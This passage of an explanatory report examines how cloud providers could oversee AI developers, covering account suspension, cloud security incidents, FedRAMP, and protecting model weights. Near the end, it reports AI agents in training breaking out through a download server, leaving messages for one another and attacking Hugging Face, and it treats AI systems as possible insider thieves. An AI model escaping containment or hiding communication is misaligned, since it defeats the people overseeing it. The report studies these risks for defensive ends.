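The government had a stronger position in both of Anthropic's disputes. It can bind every American cloud at once, so a developer can't escape by changing suppliers, and it loses no fees when a model goes offline. Its advantage was greatest in June, when it could act within hours and Anthropic would have needed weeks or months to challenge the order in court. The advantage was smaller in the Pentagon dispute, where the cloud companies had time to consult lawyers and a judge eventually blocked the broadest ban.

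### Warnings, throttling, suspension and termination

A provider can begin with a mild measure after a breach and go further, up to closing the account, if the customer doesn't respond.

| Measure | What the customer loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing yet | The customer may not act on it, as with Parler |
| Throttling: fewer chips, or fewer requests per minute | Some speed or capacity | The customer decides what to cut back |
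| Suspending one service or model | One product | The customer may get the same thing elsewhere |
| Suspending the account | Everything, until the provider restores it | The customer's own users suffer too |
| Termination | Everything, for good | The provider can no longer see what the customer does |

Threats of milder measures are often more believable because the provider would lose less by carrying them out. Both companies would know that Google would be very reluctant to terminate Anthropic's account but might be willing to hold back a small number of chips for a month.

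A provider may have the most leverage over a developer before it delivers the chips. When chips are scarce, it can offer the next cluster to another customer and lose almost nothing, so a developer that wants the cluster might accept a security audit to get it. This only works if the provider hasn't already promised the chips in a contract, and the largest developers have signed contracts that run for years.

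Mistakes do more harm when the measure is severe. Hale (2026), in *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*, reports a complaint from Railway, a company whose customers run their own software on its platform. Railway blamed Google for "incorrectly placing our account in a suspended status", which caused a major outage. This is Railway's account, but it shows why a provider should be slow to suspend a company that many others rely on, of which a developer like OpenAI is an extreme example.

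Speed matters more when the danger is immediate. If a thief were copying a model's weights, an emailed warning would be useless, and the provider should cut the connection before working out the details. The provider would have time to send several warnings if the developer were only late with a safety report.

### Stopping one model without stopping the customer

A provider that runs a model service can withdraw one model without removing the others. AWS withdrew Fable and Mythos in an evening, and customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8.

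A developer that rents chips and runs its own software is much harder to deal with, because the provider can't tell which chips are running which model. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips and uses 5,000 of them to run a model that the provider considers dangerous. If the provider takes away 5,000 chips, the developer can postpone an experiment and run the model on the chips this frees up. To be sure of stopping the model, the provider would have to take nearly all the chips, which would also cut off everyone who uses the developer's harmless models. Asking the developer to switch off the dangerous model would be better, but the provider would then be relying on the developer's cooperation.

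Blocking only some of a model's users is also difficult. The June order targeted foreigners, but neither an internet address nor a payment card proves a person's nationality.

Companies can sometimes guess where a customer is from by how it behaves. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site Leiphone reported a wave of bans on Claude accounts linked to AWS and Microsoft in China (*独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*). Anthropic doesn't allow people in China to use its products. One of the banned accounts was registered in Singapore, and apparently it was identified because it was used on a Sunday that China had made a working day to compensate for the Mid-Autumn holiday, though a Singaporean company working that Sunday to meet a Monday deadline might have looked much the same.

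## How cloud security standards were made and what they achieved

In ordinary computer security, cloud companies have influenced their customers' habits through the settings they choose for their products, and only rarely by cutting customers off. Governments and other large buyers have in turn influenced the cloud companies through approval schemes and audits.

### Shared responsibility

Cloud providers split security duties with their customers under an arrangement called shared responsibility. Roughly, the provider protects the machines and the customer protects what it puts on them. The exact division depends on the product.

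| Task | Rented server | Hosted software, such as a managed database |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider |
| Updating the operating system | Customer | Provider |
| Setting up the application and its firewall | Customer | Mostly the provider |
| Deciding who can log in, and how | Customer | Customer |
| Deciding what data to store | Customer | Customer |

Providers tend to handle their side of this well. Duffy argues in *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem* that the largest clouds guarantee investment in security that individual companies and many governments can't match. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* lists stolen credentials and wrong settings as the main ways attackers get into cloud systems, and both are usually the customer's responsibility. Google has an interest in this conclusion, but two of the best-known cloud thefts fit it.

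### Capital One, 2019

In March 2019, an intruder copied more than 100 million credit applications that Capital One, an American bank, kept on AWS. They contained about 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers, according to Getsin (2019), in *Cloud Penetration Testing the Capital One Breach*. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) and the cloud security company Wiz describe an attack that went roughly like this:

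1. Capital One had misconfigured a firewall that was supposed to screen traffic to its web applications. The intruder tricked the firewall into passing a request to another part of AWS.
2. The request went to AWS's metadata service, which gives each server temporary credentials for the other services it uses.
3. The request seemed to come from the bank's own server, so the metadata service sent back the firewall's credentials.
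4. Capital One had given the firewall much more access than it needed. With its credentials, the intruder could list and read the bank's private files, and copied nearly 30 gigabytes.

In a reply to Senator Ron Wyden, quoted in *A technical analysis of the Capital One cloud misconfiguration breach* (Stella, 2019), AWS blamed the breach on the bank's firewall error and on permissions that were "likely broader than intended". Capital One had set up both, and a federal bank regulator fined it $80 million in 2020. But AWS had designed the metadata service, which gave credentials to any program on the server that requested them, including a firewall manipulated by an outsider.

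AWS later released a second version of the metadata service, which requires a program to obtain a session token first, using a kind of request that a tricked firewall usually can't send. AWS kept the old version running so that customers' existing software wouldn't break. Customers who did nothing therefore got no extra protection.

### Snowflake, 2024

Snowflake hosts databases for other companies. Between February and October 2024, thieves took data from at least 165 of its customers and threatened to publish it. SOCRadar, a security company, lists AT&T, the bank Santander and Ticketmaster among the victims, and says the thieves took about 560 million user records from Ticketmaster.

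Connor Moucka, a 26-year-old Canadian, pleaded guilty in August 2026 to hacking a U.S. cloud storage provider. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that he also admitted to stealing the call and text histories of more than 100 million AT&T customers. The Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* puts the ransoms at over $2.5 million and the companies' losses at over $9.5 million, not counting losses to the people whose data was stolen.

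Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that the thieves had logged in with customers' stolen credentials and had not exploited any flaw in Snowflake's platform, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Malware on people's computers had collected many of these passwords, in some cases years earlier. TechTarget quotes Mandiant as saying that the affected customers didn't require multi-factor login, in which a user needs something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. They also hadn't limited logins to trusted networks, and many had not changed their passwords for as long as four years. Any one of these precautions would probably have prevented many of the thefts.

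All three were the customers' responsibility. But 165 organisations made the same mistake, so the product probably made it too easy, and only Snowflake could fix that for everyone. It made multi-factor login the default for people using new accounts from October 2024, and then began phasing out password-only logins.

Google uses the phrase "shared fate" for the idea that a provider should also help customers with their side of security. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* suggests that customers need this help. In the second half of 2025, attackers increasingly got in through software that customers hadn't updated and firewall rules they had made too loose, while Google's own infrastructure stayed secure.

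### Changing the defaults

The easiest way for a provider to help is to change the default settings. In January 2023, AWS began automatically encrypting all new files in its storage service. In April, it began blocking public access to new storage areas, called buckets, unless the customer allows it. Customers had been able to turn on both protections for years, but many had mistakenly left private files open to anyone on the internet.

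Blocking public access probably did more good than encryption. Encryption protects files from someone who steals a disk, but AWS decrypts files for anyone with the right credentials, so encryption would not have stopped the Capital One intruder. It is hard to say how many leaks the new defaults have prevented, because older buckets kept their settings and nobody can count the mistakes customers would otherwise have made.

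The large clouds went further and made multi-factor login compulsory. AWS began in May 2024 with the most powerful user on some accounts, Microsoft began in October 2024 with people who manage Azure, and Google announced in November 2024 that it would require it in stages during 2025. Extra login steps annoy people, so a provider acting alone might have worried about losing customers. Because all three moved within about a year, customers who disliked the requirement had few alternatives.

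There is good evidence that multi-factor login works. In 2023, Microsoft researchers estimated that it cuts the risk of a break-in to a business account by about 99%, and by nearly as much if the password has already leaked. But people who choose to turn it on may be more careful in other ways. Google's experience with personal accounts better shows what happens when a company turns it on for its users. Google enrolled 150 million people automatically in 2021 and reported half as many break-ins among them. The two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because Google already blocked many suspicious logins, but they suggest that a compulsory measure may achieve less than studies of volunteers imply.

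Multi-factor login also only works for people. A program that calls a cloud service can't enter a code from a phone, so it uses a stored key. The Storm-2139 network got into Azure's OpenAI service with credentials that customers had left exposed online, and those credentials would still have worked if employees had been required to use multi-factor login.

### Purchasing: the American government's approval scheme

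Defaults deal mainly with customers' mistakes. Customers also want to know whether the provider is doing its own part to keep the service secure. The American government, the largest customer, set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in December 2011 to check this. FedRAMP gives agencies a common security assessment of each cloud service, so they don't each have to start from scratch.

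Until 2026, FedRAMP had three levels, Low, Moderate and High, based on how much harm a breach could cause. Each level required security controls from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with more than 300 at Moderate and more than 400 at High. A provider typically documented its controls, hired an outside firm to test them and found an agency to sponsor its application.

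A company that builds its product on an approved cloud can inherit some of that cloud's security controls. If a small firm runs tax software on AWS, for example, it doesn't have to prove again that AWS guards its data centres. Security Boulevard's *GAO Report Details FedRAMP ATO Challenges and Costs* (2024) notes that this shortens the approval process. Inheriting controls also spreads the hyperscalers' practices to hundreds of smaller companies and gives them another reason to rent from a hyperscaler.

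Agencies' use of FedRAMP grew quickly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 390 authorisations by 24 agencies in June 2017 and 926 two years later. But 15 of the agencies sometimes bypassed FedRAMP, and one used 90 cloud services that were not authorised through the programme. A 2024 GAO report found nine agencies still using unapproved services. The White House budget office requires agencies to use FedRAMP but had not acted on GAO's advice to monitor whether they do.

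Thirteen providers told GAO that they had spent a total of $12.4 million on their first approvals, an average of about $950,000 each, with individual costs ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. GAO cautions that companies and agencies estimated their costs in different ways. Such costs are a much greater burden for a start-up than for Amazon. FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds* reports complaints that the scheme is slow, costly and inconsistent, and keeps some companies out of the market.

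FedRAMP also approved GCC High, a version of Microsoft's cloud for sensitive government data, despite its own reviewers' doubts about the product's security. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit.”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that reviewers asked Microsoft for years to explain fully how it protects information as it moves between servers, and Microsoft couldn't. In late 2024, before the approval, the reviewers wrote that they lacked confidence in assessing the system's overall security. Tony Sager, who spent more than three decades at the National Security Agency, called the process "security theater".

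Part of the problem was money. ProPublica concluded in its investigation that Microsoft had worn down an under-resourced team over five years. The outside firms that test a provider's controls also have a conflict of interest, because the provider hires and pays them.

### The 2026 overhaul

In early 2025, FedRAMP began replacing its process with a faster one called FedRAMP 20x. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that 20x was open to all providers, under new rules that everyone must follow from January 2027. FedRAMP will stop taking applications under the old process in June 2027. Classes A to D replace the three levels, although Class D, the most demanding, had yet to be piloted under the new process in June 2026.

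The new rules rely less on long documents. Providers must supply machine-readable evidence, taken from their working systems where possible. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), they must also report every quarter. A provider that doesn't keep up can lose its approval.

FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that the scheme now issues a "certification" instead of an "authorization" because many people wrongly believed that one approval meant the whole government had accepted the risk. Each agency still has to decide whether a service is safe enough for its purposes.

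Regular evidence from real systems should be more informative than a plan a provider writes for an assessor. But FedRAMP has dropped most of the specific requirements it used to add to NIST's controls, and expects providers to set their own and compete on quality. A provider could set itself easy requirements, and agencies would need the staff to notice.

### Audits for everyone else

Cloud companies didn't write the main standards alone. Private companies can't run their own version of FedRAMP, so they usually ask a provider for an audit report or certificate.

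| Standard | Who wrote it | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants | A company's controls for security, and for other areas such as privacy if the company includes them |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC | Whether the company has a working system for finding and managing security risks |
| ISO/IEC 27017 | The same two bodies | Extra controls for cloud services, including the split of duties with customers |
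| Cloud Controls Matrix | The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group | About 200 cloud controls, matched to other standards |

A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers whether a company has designed suitable controls. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also uses samples to test whether the controls worked over a period, often six months to a year. If a company's rule is to close a departing employee's account within a day, the auditor might pick 25 people who left during that period and check when each account was closed.

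The Cloud Controls Matrix is useful mainly for comparing providers, because it sets out which duties belong to the provider and which to the customer. Providers can post their answers in a public register. Outside auditors have checked some entries, but others are self-assessments.

These audits save a lot of repeated work, since AWS couldn't let every customer inspect its data centres. They also give small companies a list of sensible security measures. But the audited company chooses which products to include and often pays the auditor. An audit of Snowflake also would not have revealed whether its customer AT&T had turned on multi-factor login.

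Auditors also check whether a company follows its procedures, and don't normally search its software for unknown flaws. A company with excellent procedures for fixing bugs can therefore still have hundreds that it doesn't know about. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, a widely used Microsoft product for sharing documents. In a ProPublica story that Techdirt republished, Dudley (2026) reports that a Microsoft manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up.

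### The theft of American officials' email

In May and June 2023, hackers broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, this time through no fault of the customers. They read the mail of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and links it to China.

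The most detailed account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a group of officials and private-sector experts, investigated major incidents for the US government.

The hackers had a stolen signing key. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email, an identity system issues a token, a piece of data that identifies them, and signs it with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone with the key can make tokens for other people's accounts.

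Microsoft had created this key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a major outage, and it had no alarm for keys that were too old. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government mailboxes too. Microsoft also kept no list of the tokens it had issued, so its servers accepted forged ones.

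The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in. The department's security team had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when an unfamiliar program opened a mailbox. The rule used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence, which the Commerce Department didn't have. After the attack, Microsoft could turn the log on for Commerce but couldn't supply records from earlier weeks, because it hadn't kept them.

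Free logs alone would not have been enough, since the board heard that few organisations studied this log in detail. The State Department had both the log and analysts with three years' experience of looking for suspicious access to mailboxes, and their work ended up protecting the other customers as well.

Microsoft's explanation of the theft made matters worse. In September 2023 it announced that the hackers had most probably found the key in a "crash dump", a file that a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, and told the board so in November, but it didn't correct its public account until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. It still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

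The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It based this partly on the better defences of other large providers. Google rebuilt its identity system after hackers broke into the company in 2009, and now records many of the tokens it issues so that it can recognise forgeries. AWS has customers sign each request separately, which leaves no reusable token to steal. Oracle gives each customer its own keys. Investigators have linked Storm-0558 to the 2009 attack on Google, so Microsoft had been slow to learn from a well-known attack on a competitor.

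The board found that the government's security requirements did not consistently cover the handling of signing keys or tokens. A provider could therefore pass its assessments despite a weakness that put almost every mailbox it hosted at risk.

### What Microsoft and the government did next

Microsoft cancelled the stolen key in late June 2023, fixed the flaw that had let it open business mailboxes and replaced its other signing keys. In July, after government pressure, it promised to give ordinary business customers logs that had previously cost extra. In November it announced a programme of improvements called the Secure Future Initiative. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a member of the board, wrote that he had seen "significant effort by Microsoft" to improve its basic security.

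Brad Smith told a congressional committee in June 2024 that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified. That September, Microsoft reported that it now stored the relevant signing keys in specialised hardware and replaced them automatically. These changes would fix two of the main weaknesses, though the evidence for them comes from Microsoft. FedRAMP's reviewers still lacked confidence in GCC High late that year.

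The board made 25 recommendations, several aimed at all cloud companies. It wanted providers to log all access to customers' business data, keep the logs for at least six months and give them to customers at no extra charge. It wanted the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to check each year which security practices the major providers had adopted and publish the results, including the names of any that refused to answer. It also wanted FedRAMP to have the power to conduct special reviews after serious incidents.

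The board had no power to order any of this, but its report embarrassed Microsoft into changes that years of audits had not produced. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the board's members.

### Which lessons apply to AI

Defaults could help with AI as well. Bedrock's adjustable filters are off until the customer sets them up, much as AWS left the blocking of public storage to its customers before 2023. Turning the filters on by default would protect customers who never read the guidance. But a filter sometimes blocks a legitimate request, so more customers would have a reason to switch it off than with AWS's default file encryption, which hardly anyone notices.

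Like the investigators at the Commerce Department, people investigating AI misuse will often need records from before anyone suspected a problem. Searching AI records intrudes more on privacy, though. The log that investigators used to detect Storm-0558 recorded which programs opened which mailboxes, so nobody had to read the emails. But a customer who asks a model for help with a cyberattack may look like any other until someone reads the requests.

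Approval schemes for AI would need to move much faster. FedRAMP struggled with GCC High for five years, and ChatGPT has existed for only four. An AI regulator would also face companies as persistent as Microsoft, and would need enough expert staff to keep refusing them approval.

The biggest difference is that cloud security has clearer things to test for than AI safety does. An auditor can find out whether a storage bucket is public by trying to open it, and everyone agrees that a bank shouldn't leave Social Security numbers in a public bucket. AI models can be tested too, as in the jailbreaking test on which a DeepSeek model did so badly. But a model that passes may fail when someone invents a better jailbreak, and experts disagree about which abilities are dangerous. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 was partly about this. Standards written for AI have to deal with this disagreement as well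 as technical details.

The older standards are more useful for preventing the theft of model weights, because stealing a file from a server is an ordinary security problem, even if the thieves are unusually capable, and because the developer also wants to prevent it. Much of the progress in cloud security came about because customers suffered from breaches and asked for certificates, logs and better defaults. If a model helps someone make a poison, the victims probably have no contract with the developer or the cloud company, so they can't ask either for protections.

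Customers also used FedRAMP and the audits to make demands of cloud companies. Overseeing AI through the cloud would mostly require cloud companies to make demands of their customers. The closest precedent is compulsory multi-factor login, an unpopular rule that three competitors imposed on their customers at about the same time. That is encouraging, but the rule required little of customers and protected their own accounts. Amazon would find it much harder to make Anthropic delay a profitable model to protect other people.

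## Protecting model weights in rented data centres

A developer owns its model weights, but its cloud provider owns the machines they run on, employs the technicians and controls the building. Both want to keep the weights safe, but the developer can do its own part well and still lose them through a mistake by the provider that the developer never sees.

### What a thief gains

According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), a frontier model's weights are the product of nearly everything that makes it expensive to develop. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only some chips and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

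Theft also removes most of the safeguards. The filters that check prompts and answers run on the developer's or the cloud company's machines, so a thief can run the model without them. Nobody monitors the thief's requests or can cut off access. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and a little extra training can remove them, as the $200 experiment on Llama 2 Chat showed. The developer can't retrieve the stolen weights, either. By RAND's count, at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had leaked permanently by 2024.

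The harm from stealing a model depends on how far ahead it is of models anyone can download. If a downloadable model will match it in four months, the thief gains access to that capability four months early. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argues that security would matter even if China caught up with American developers, because an intruder could also sabotage a model or its training data.

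### Where the weights are exposed

Model weights are stored in a data centre as a file, and encrypting the disk copy protects it unless a thief also gets the key. To run the model, the machine normally decrypts the weights and loads them into the chips' memory, where anyone who can copy that memory can take the model. Administrators are a third weak point, because both the cloud provider and the developer renting its machines employ people whose accounts have broad access.

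Firmware, the built-in software that controls a device such as a network card, is easier to overlook. If an intruder alters it, the change can survive a complete wipe of the server's disks. Finally, an attacker can enter the building in person. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

When a developer rents whole servers, the duties divide roughly like this:

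| Weak point | Developer's part | Provider's part |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypt the weights, guard the keys, keep few copies | Keep customers' storage separate |
| Chip memory | Run as little other software as possible beside the model | Keep other customers out; offer confidential computing |
| Administrators | Give staff temporary access, with a colleague's approval | Restrict and log what its own staff can do |
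| Firmware | Ask for proof of what is installed | Update it, and reinstall it between customers |
| Building | Ask for audits and access records | Guard the site and search it for unauthorised devices |

When a cloud company operates the model service, as AWS does with Bedrock, it takes on much of the security work that would otherwise fall to the developer. AWS runs Claude there in accounts that Anthropic can't enter, so Anthropic has to trust AWS to protect the weights as well as the building.

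Developers have published more about their share of security controls than cloud providers have about theirs. Anthropic (2026) lists controls it planned in October 2024, under which no employee would have permanent, high-level access to weights. Someone who needed temporary access would have to give a reason, use a hardware security key and get another employee's approval. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

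The size of a frontier model helps defenders because large weights take longer to copy. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief who could send out 100 million bits a second would need about 44 hours to copy them. If the hardware capped outgoing data at one million bits a second, the theft would take about six months. Text answers are small, but a data centre that serves millions of people sends a lot of them, so a cap that low might also block customers. Some of RAND's experts thought that limits on outgoing data were extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

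### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and abilities, and defined a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login; a cloud provider's ordinary data centres |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; keys in a dedicated system |
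| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations, which they can mount more than 100 times a year | Confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those in production use; eight layers |

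To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for each group of attackers, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND then put each defence at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it defends against. It also adjusted the levels after further discussion, partly because good security needs several defences in case one fails.

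The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some said the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about attackers who rarely reveal what they can do.

A developer gets many of the protections in RAND's security level 1 (SL1) just by renting from a modern cloud provider. At SL4, RAND does not trust general-purpose hardware at critical points and says data centres may need a different set-up, which a tenant can't arrange alone. Cloud companies could therefore greatly influence weight security by deciding which levels their data centres can support.

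### How close anyone is to the top

In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Thiergart said this was a personal estimate, since companies don't publish their levels.

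Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. It wants American developers to have the option of SL5 by about 2028, and expects this to require cooperation between developers, hyperscalers and the government. SL5 would require much simpler systems, because every extra component gives attackers another possible way in. It is unclear whether a model at SL5 could still answer questions from the public. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the task force has been building prototypes, while developers' security teams try to improve security without slowing development.

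Stronger security for weights would not fully address two threats. One is the theft of research methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to cover these methods, which can leak in a conversation or a conference talk. A cloud company can do very little to prevent such leaks. Better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a rival who steals them may soon be able to train a similar model.

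The other threat is the model itself. Thiergart recommends treating AI systems as possible insiders, and events in 2026 made this idea seem less far-fetched. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI was training broke into a software download server, used it to leave messages for one another and reached the internet through it. In July, agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The attack seems to have concerned a test they were taking rather than anyone's weights, but agents capable of such an attack might also be able to copy a model.

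### The dispute over Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to what its models can do. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company adopted a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, separate from RAND's SL3.

Later that year, Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic was breaking this policy because of where it kept its weights. The policy promised that Claude would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Its list of attackers included "corporate espionage teams". The argument goes like this:

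1. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are corporations, so any espionage teams they have are on the list.
2. Claude is available in many of their regions, so its weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive could get a team into one of these buildings, for example by having someone alter the access logs.
4. A competent team with free access to a running machine could extract the weights.
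5. Anthropic is therefore not protected against some of the attackers on its list.

The policy excluded two kinds of attackers. The first was about ten private groups with the resources of a state. Habryka thought this exclusion did not cover Amazon and Google, because too many other companies were as capable as they were. The second was "sophisticated insiders", which the policy defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic had widened this second exclusion on May 14, 2025. Before then, it covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

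Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that it applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, with no exceptions for clouds, but he couldn't discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky replied that the May change put Habryka's scenario outside the policy. He thought "insider" naturally included people at other companies with authorised access, and pointed to a definition from the government's cybersecurity agency.

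Habryka objected that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own people. He estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000–3,000 people from the threats Anthropic had promised to guard against, instead of the 50–100 he had expected. Karnofsky doubted that so many people at the partners had authorised access to weights. But the policy defined insiders by their access to the *systems*, which a data centre technician may well have without being authorised to see any weights. Karnofsky acknowledged he didn't know why Anthropic had worded the definition that way. If he was right that only people with authorised access to weights counted as insiders, Anthropic's promise did cover attacks by such a technician.

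Habryka had the stronger argument about wording. A promise to resist corporate spies is much weaker if it leaves out the three corporations that house the model, all of which were already training their own models. He had less evidence about the machines. He inferred from public lists of regions that Anthropic had no special arrangements, but Clinton's reply implies that it might have some. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the contracts or the buildings.

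They also disagreed about whether a cloud company would ever try. Habryka put the chance that at least one of the three had a capable espionage team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6%. Critics replied that this would be a felony and that a company like Microsoft had far too much to lose. Habryka imagined a case in which 30% of Microsoft's value depended on having the best model, stealing Claude raised its chance of that by 10 percentage points, and the chance of getting caught was 10%. The expected gain would then be 3% of the company's value, so the theft would be worth the risk only if getting caught cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value and its executives were willing to risk prison.

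Anthropic made the May change because it thought theft by insiders added little to the main danger, which was large numbers of people getting weapons advice from an unguarded model. It thought they were more likely to get that advice through a jailbreak that works on every kind of question than through stolen weights. This argument is reasonable for terrorists but less convincing for a competitor, who would have other uses for the weights.

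One participant in the discussion suggested that poor security might be good for the world, since companies would have less reason to race if rivals could steal the results. Other governments could also inspect a stolen model for dangers. But other people could get copies too, and the participant agreed that theft was a terrible way to audit a developer.

### What the policy says now

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording. Anthropic instead rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses ASL-3 only as a name for protections Anthropic already has. It calls fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and asks developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe.

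For the riskiest models, Anthropic's new policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry, but the company doesn't promise to reach that level unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, but the company now thinks some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. It does promise to fund ambitious security research.

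The policy's treatment of rivals also bears on Habryka's scenario. It states that if a credible safety regime covered the whole industry, the companies under it "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". Google and Microsoft train models as well as rent out machines, so the regime would presumably cover them. Anthropic would then rely on the regime's inspectors and penalties to protect its weights from the companies that host them.

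### Confidential inference

Anthropic could rely less on its landlords' honesty if their staff never had the weights in readable form. Confidential inference applies confidential computing to the running of a model. It could work as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to the cloud, and keeps the key.
2. A machine in the data centre starts in protected mode and uses attestation to prove to the developer's key server that it is running approved software.
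3. The server sends the key in a form that only that machine can open.
4. The machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and answers users' requests, which also travel encrypted.

With confidential computing, an administrator who copied the disk or looked into the memory would get only scrambled data. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was an important next step for weight security, though in 2024 it wasn't ready for production. By late 2025, Anthropic had published a paper on how to do it. Habryka noted that most of the paper's recommendations were not yet standard practice in data centres, and took it as a hint that Anthropic's providers did not fully meet them. That may be right, but a company might also publish such a paper to persuade the whole industry to build what it describes.

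The method is weakest against the attacker in Habryka's scenario because, like attestation, it usually relies on nobody tampering with the hardware, and the owner of the building has the best opportunity to tamper with it. It would still make the theft slower and harder to hide, since copying the memory would no longer be enough.

Protection also has to cover every copy of the weights. Anthropic runs Claude on four families of chips at several clouds, and a thief would look for any site left unprotected. Other attacks bypass encryption. A dishonest employee of the developer might get a malicious program onto the approved list, or a competitor might train an imitation on the model's answers.

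Confidential inference would also make misuse harder to monitor. AWS stores and reviews requests to Claude Fable 5, which it couldn't do if only the protected machine could read them. The developer could put the monitoring software inside the protected machine and let it release only suspicious requests. But this would add code next to the weights, where RAND recommends having as little as possible.

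### What SemiAnalysis found

Other customers can be a danger too. The research firm SemiAnalysis rates companies that rent out AI chips, and between April and July 2026 it ran extensive tests on 32 clusters from 25 providers. Nanos and colleagues report that many of them did a poor job of isolating customers from one another. The testers acted as ordinary customers and used only publicly known weaknesses, some more than three years old.

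At one provider, several customers shared the same control software, which was more than two years out of date. The testers used two of their own accounts to show that they could run code in one from the other. An attacker who did this to another customer's account could probably copy a model from it. One of the other customers sold access to AI models, so an attacker might have been able to read its users' prompts and change the answers they received. The provider took a few months to fix the problem.

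Another provider gave each customer a dashboard that seemed to show only that customer's machines, but the access key behind it could read every customer's records, including those of banks, telephone companies and a national intelligence agency. At a third, a misconfigured internal network let the testers see 532 machines and connections, many belonging to others. A fourth had misconfigured its network so badly that the testers could see 80 machines but couldn't connect their own four to one another.

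The tests also found the firmware problem. Many AI servers have an Nvidia network card that is itself a small computer, and providers use it to keep customers separate from one another. By default, the card trusts whoever administers the server, which is the customer in a cloud that rents out whole servers. The testers checked only a handful of providers for this and found at least one server where the customer could reach the card. A malicious customer could make changes to such a card that remain when the next customer rents the server.

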